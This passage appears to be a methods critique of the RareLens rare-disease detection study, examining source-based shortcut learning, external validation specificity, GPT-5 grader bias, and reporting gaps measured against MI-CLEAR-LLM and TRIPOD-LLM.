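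A system trained on such a dataset could learn to recognise case reports instead of rare diseases. It would have many clues to use, such as the younger patients and shorter summaries that Zhao and colleagues found in published cases. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite every case into the same set of fields, which should remove some differences in style. But the rewriting would not change a patient's age or restore the unrelated illnesses that case reports tend to leave out.

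This shortcut could score well. In an invented example, 90% of the rare cases come from case reports and 80% of the others come from hospital records. Without using any medical information, a program could label every case report rare and every hospital record not rare. Its sensitivity would be 90% and its specificity 80%, for an average of 85%. RareAlert's average is 85.6%, so it could be using the shortcut, though the similar score doesn't show that it is.

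Results are mixed on a separate set of 1,287 cases, which Chen and colleagues describe as independent of all the development data and subject to the same quality criteria. RareAlert's sensitivity hardly changed, at 0.784, which is reassuring. They do not give its specificity in the text, but they report that accuracy was between 76.4% and 82.9% for the system, for unaided physicians and for physicians who could consult it. With 371 rare cases in the set, that range puts RareAlert's specificity between about 0.76 and 0.85, compared with 0.935 in the original test, so the share of common cases that set off a false alarm more than doubled. This could happen if RareAlert had relied on the look of hospital records and the records changed, or if the new cases were harder.

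The best test would be to score RareAlert on case reports alone and then on hospital records alone. Its main result is an area under the curve of 0.917, which means a randomly chosen rare case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen common one about 92% of the time. If the figure were as high within each source, recognising the source could not explain it. The supplement's breakdown by medical specialty does not answer the question, because a single specialty can contain both kinds of document.

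The mix of sources affects the label check too. Many hospital records concern common problems, so agreement on them is easy. If 600 of the 1,000 test cases were hospital records with no disagreements, all eight disagreements would fall among the 400 case reports, and the disagreement rate there would be 2% instead of the overall 0.8%. The overall rate may therefore be too low for someone who wants only the case reports.

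### The models that graded treatments and diagnoses

Chen and colleagues tested two of their AI graders the same way they tested the labels, using 500 cases for tuning and another 500 for each comparison with human reviewers. GPT-5 nano, which judged whether a diagnosis was correct, agreed with the reviewers 97.6% of the time (kappa 0.95). GPT-5, which judged whether a treatment was appropriate, agreed with them 86% of the time (kappa 0.63).

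The treatment figure needs more caution than it may seem to. On 452 test cases, the RareLens treatment system put an appropriate treatment first 89.8% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-5, its closest rival. That lead of about seven points is half the rate at which the grader and the reviewers disagreed. The grader's mistakes might affect both systems equally and cancel out. However, GPT-5 had also supplied the verdicts on which Chen and colleagues trained their system, so it could have learned GPT-5's preferences, including any that doctors do not share. Human reviewers could settle the matter by grading the top treatments from both systems, which is manageable for 452 cases.

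### What reporting guidelines ask for

Several published checklists cover this kind of work. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) updated MI-CLEAR-LLM, a short checklist for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. Its items include the exact model and version, the full prompts and how the researchers tuned them, how the study handled random variation, and whether the test data were independent. TRIPOD-LLM is longer and covers more kinds of study. For studies where people label text, its items cover the labelers' instructions, number and background, and how well they agreed with each other. In February 2026, Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen published an international consensus checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*.

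Researchers usually apply these checklists to the model they are evaluating, and RareLens used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 behind the scenes to build the data. The same information matters there. McKinney and colleagues advise researchers to publish the prompts for models that do such supporting work and to have people review a sample of the output. Chen and colleagues cite neither MI-CLEAR-LLM nor TRIPOD-LLM. Set against the two lists, their account of the labels looks like this:

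| Item | What Chen and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Independent test data | Yes, 1,000 cases sampled separately |
| Agreement between AI and reviewers on the labels | 99.2%, kappa 0.98 |
| Agreement on screening | No figure |
| Number and expertise of the reviewers | "Human experts" for the tuning, no details for the test |
| Whether reviewers saw the AI's answer first | No information |
| Whether they read the full report or only the extracted diagnosis | No information |
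| Agreement between reviewers | No figure |
| Model versions | Names such as "GPT-5", without version dates |

The questions about what the reviewers saw are probably the most important, because anchoring or unnoticed extraction errors could produce 99.2% agreement even if fewer of the labels are correct. The reviewers' expertise matters too. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of studies in healthcare, treats evaluators' expertise and professional roles as one of three core dimensions of human evaluation.

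Gaps like these are common. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied TRIPOD-LLM to kidney disease research and found that studies often left out details of their prompts and seldom shared their code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) describes methods and reporting in radiology as highly variable. RareLens is more open than many such studies. Chen and colleagues have released their code and 500 randomly chosen cases, of which about 136 should be rare. Outsiders could look up the cases that come from published reports and check their labels.

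Fuller reporting need not take much space. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (2026), which follows TRIPOD-LLM, describes separately how its researchers developed the model, built the reference standard and tested the model on outside data. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in one sentence that two board-certified emergency physicians scored every answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it. They give the physicians' initials, which show that both are authors of the study. They also report that the two agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they answer MI-CLEAR-LLM item by item in a supplement.

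The most useful addition to RareLens would be two-by-two tables for the 1,000 test cases, one for case reports and one for hospital records. Those eight numbers would show which way the disagreements went, how often each kind of document described a rare disease, and whether the labels are as reliable for case reports as they are overall.
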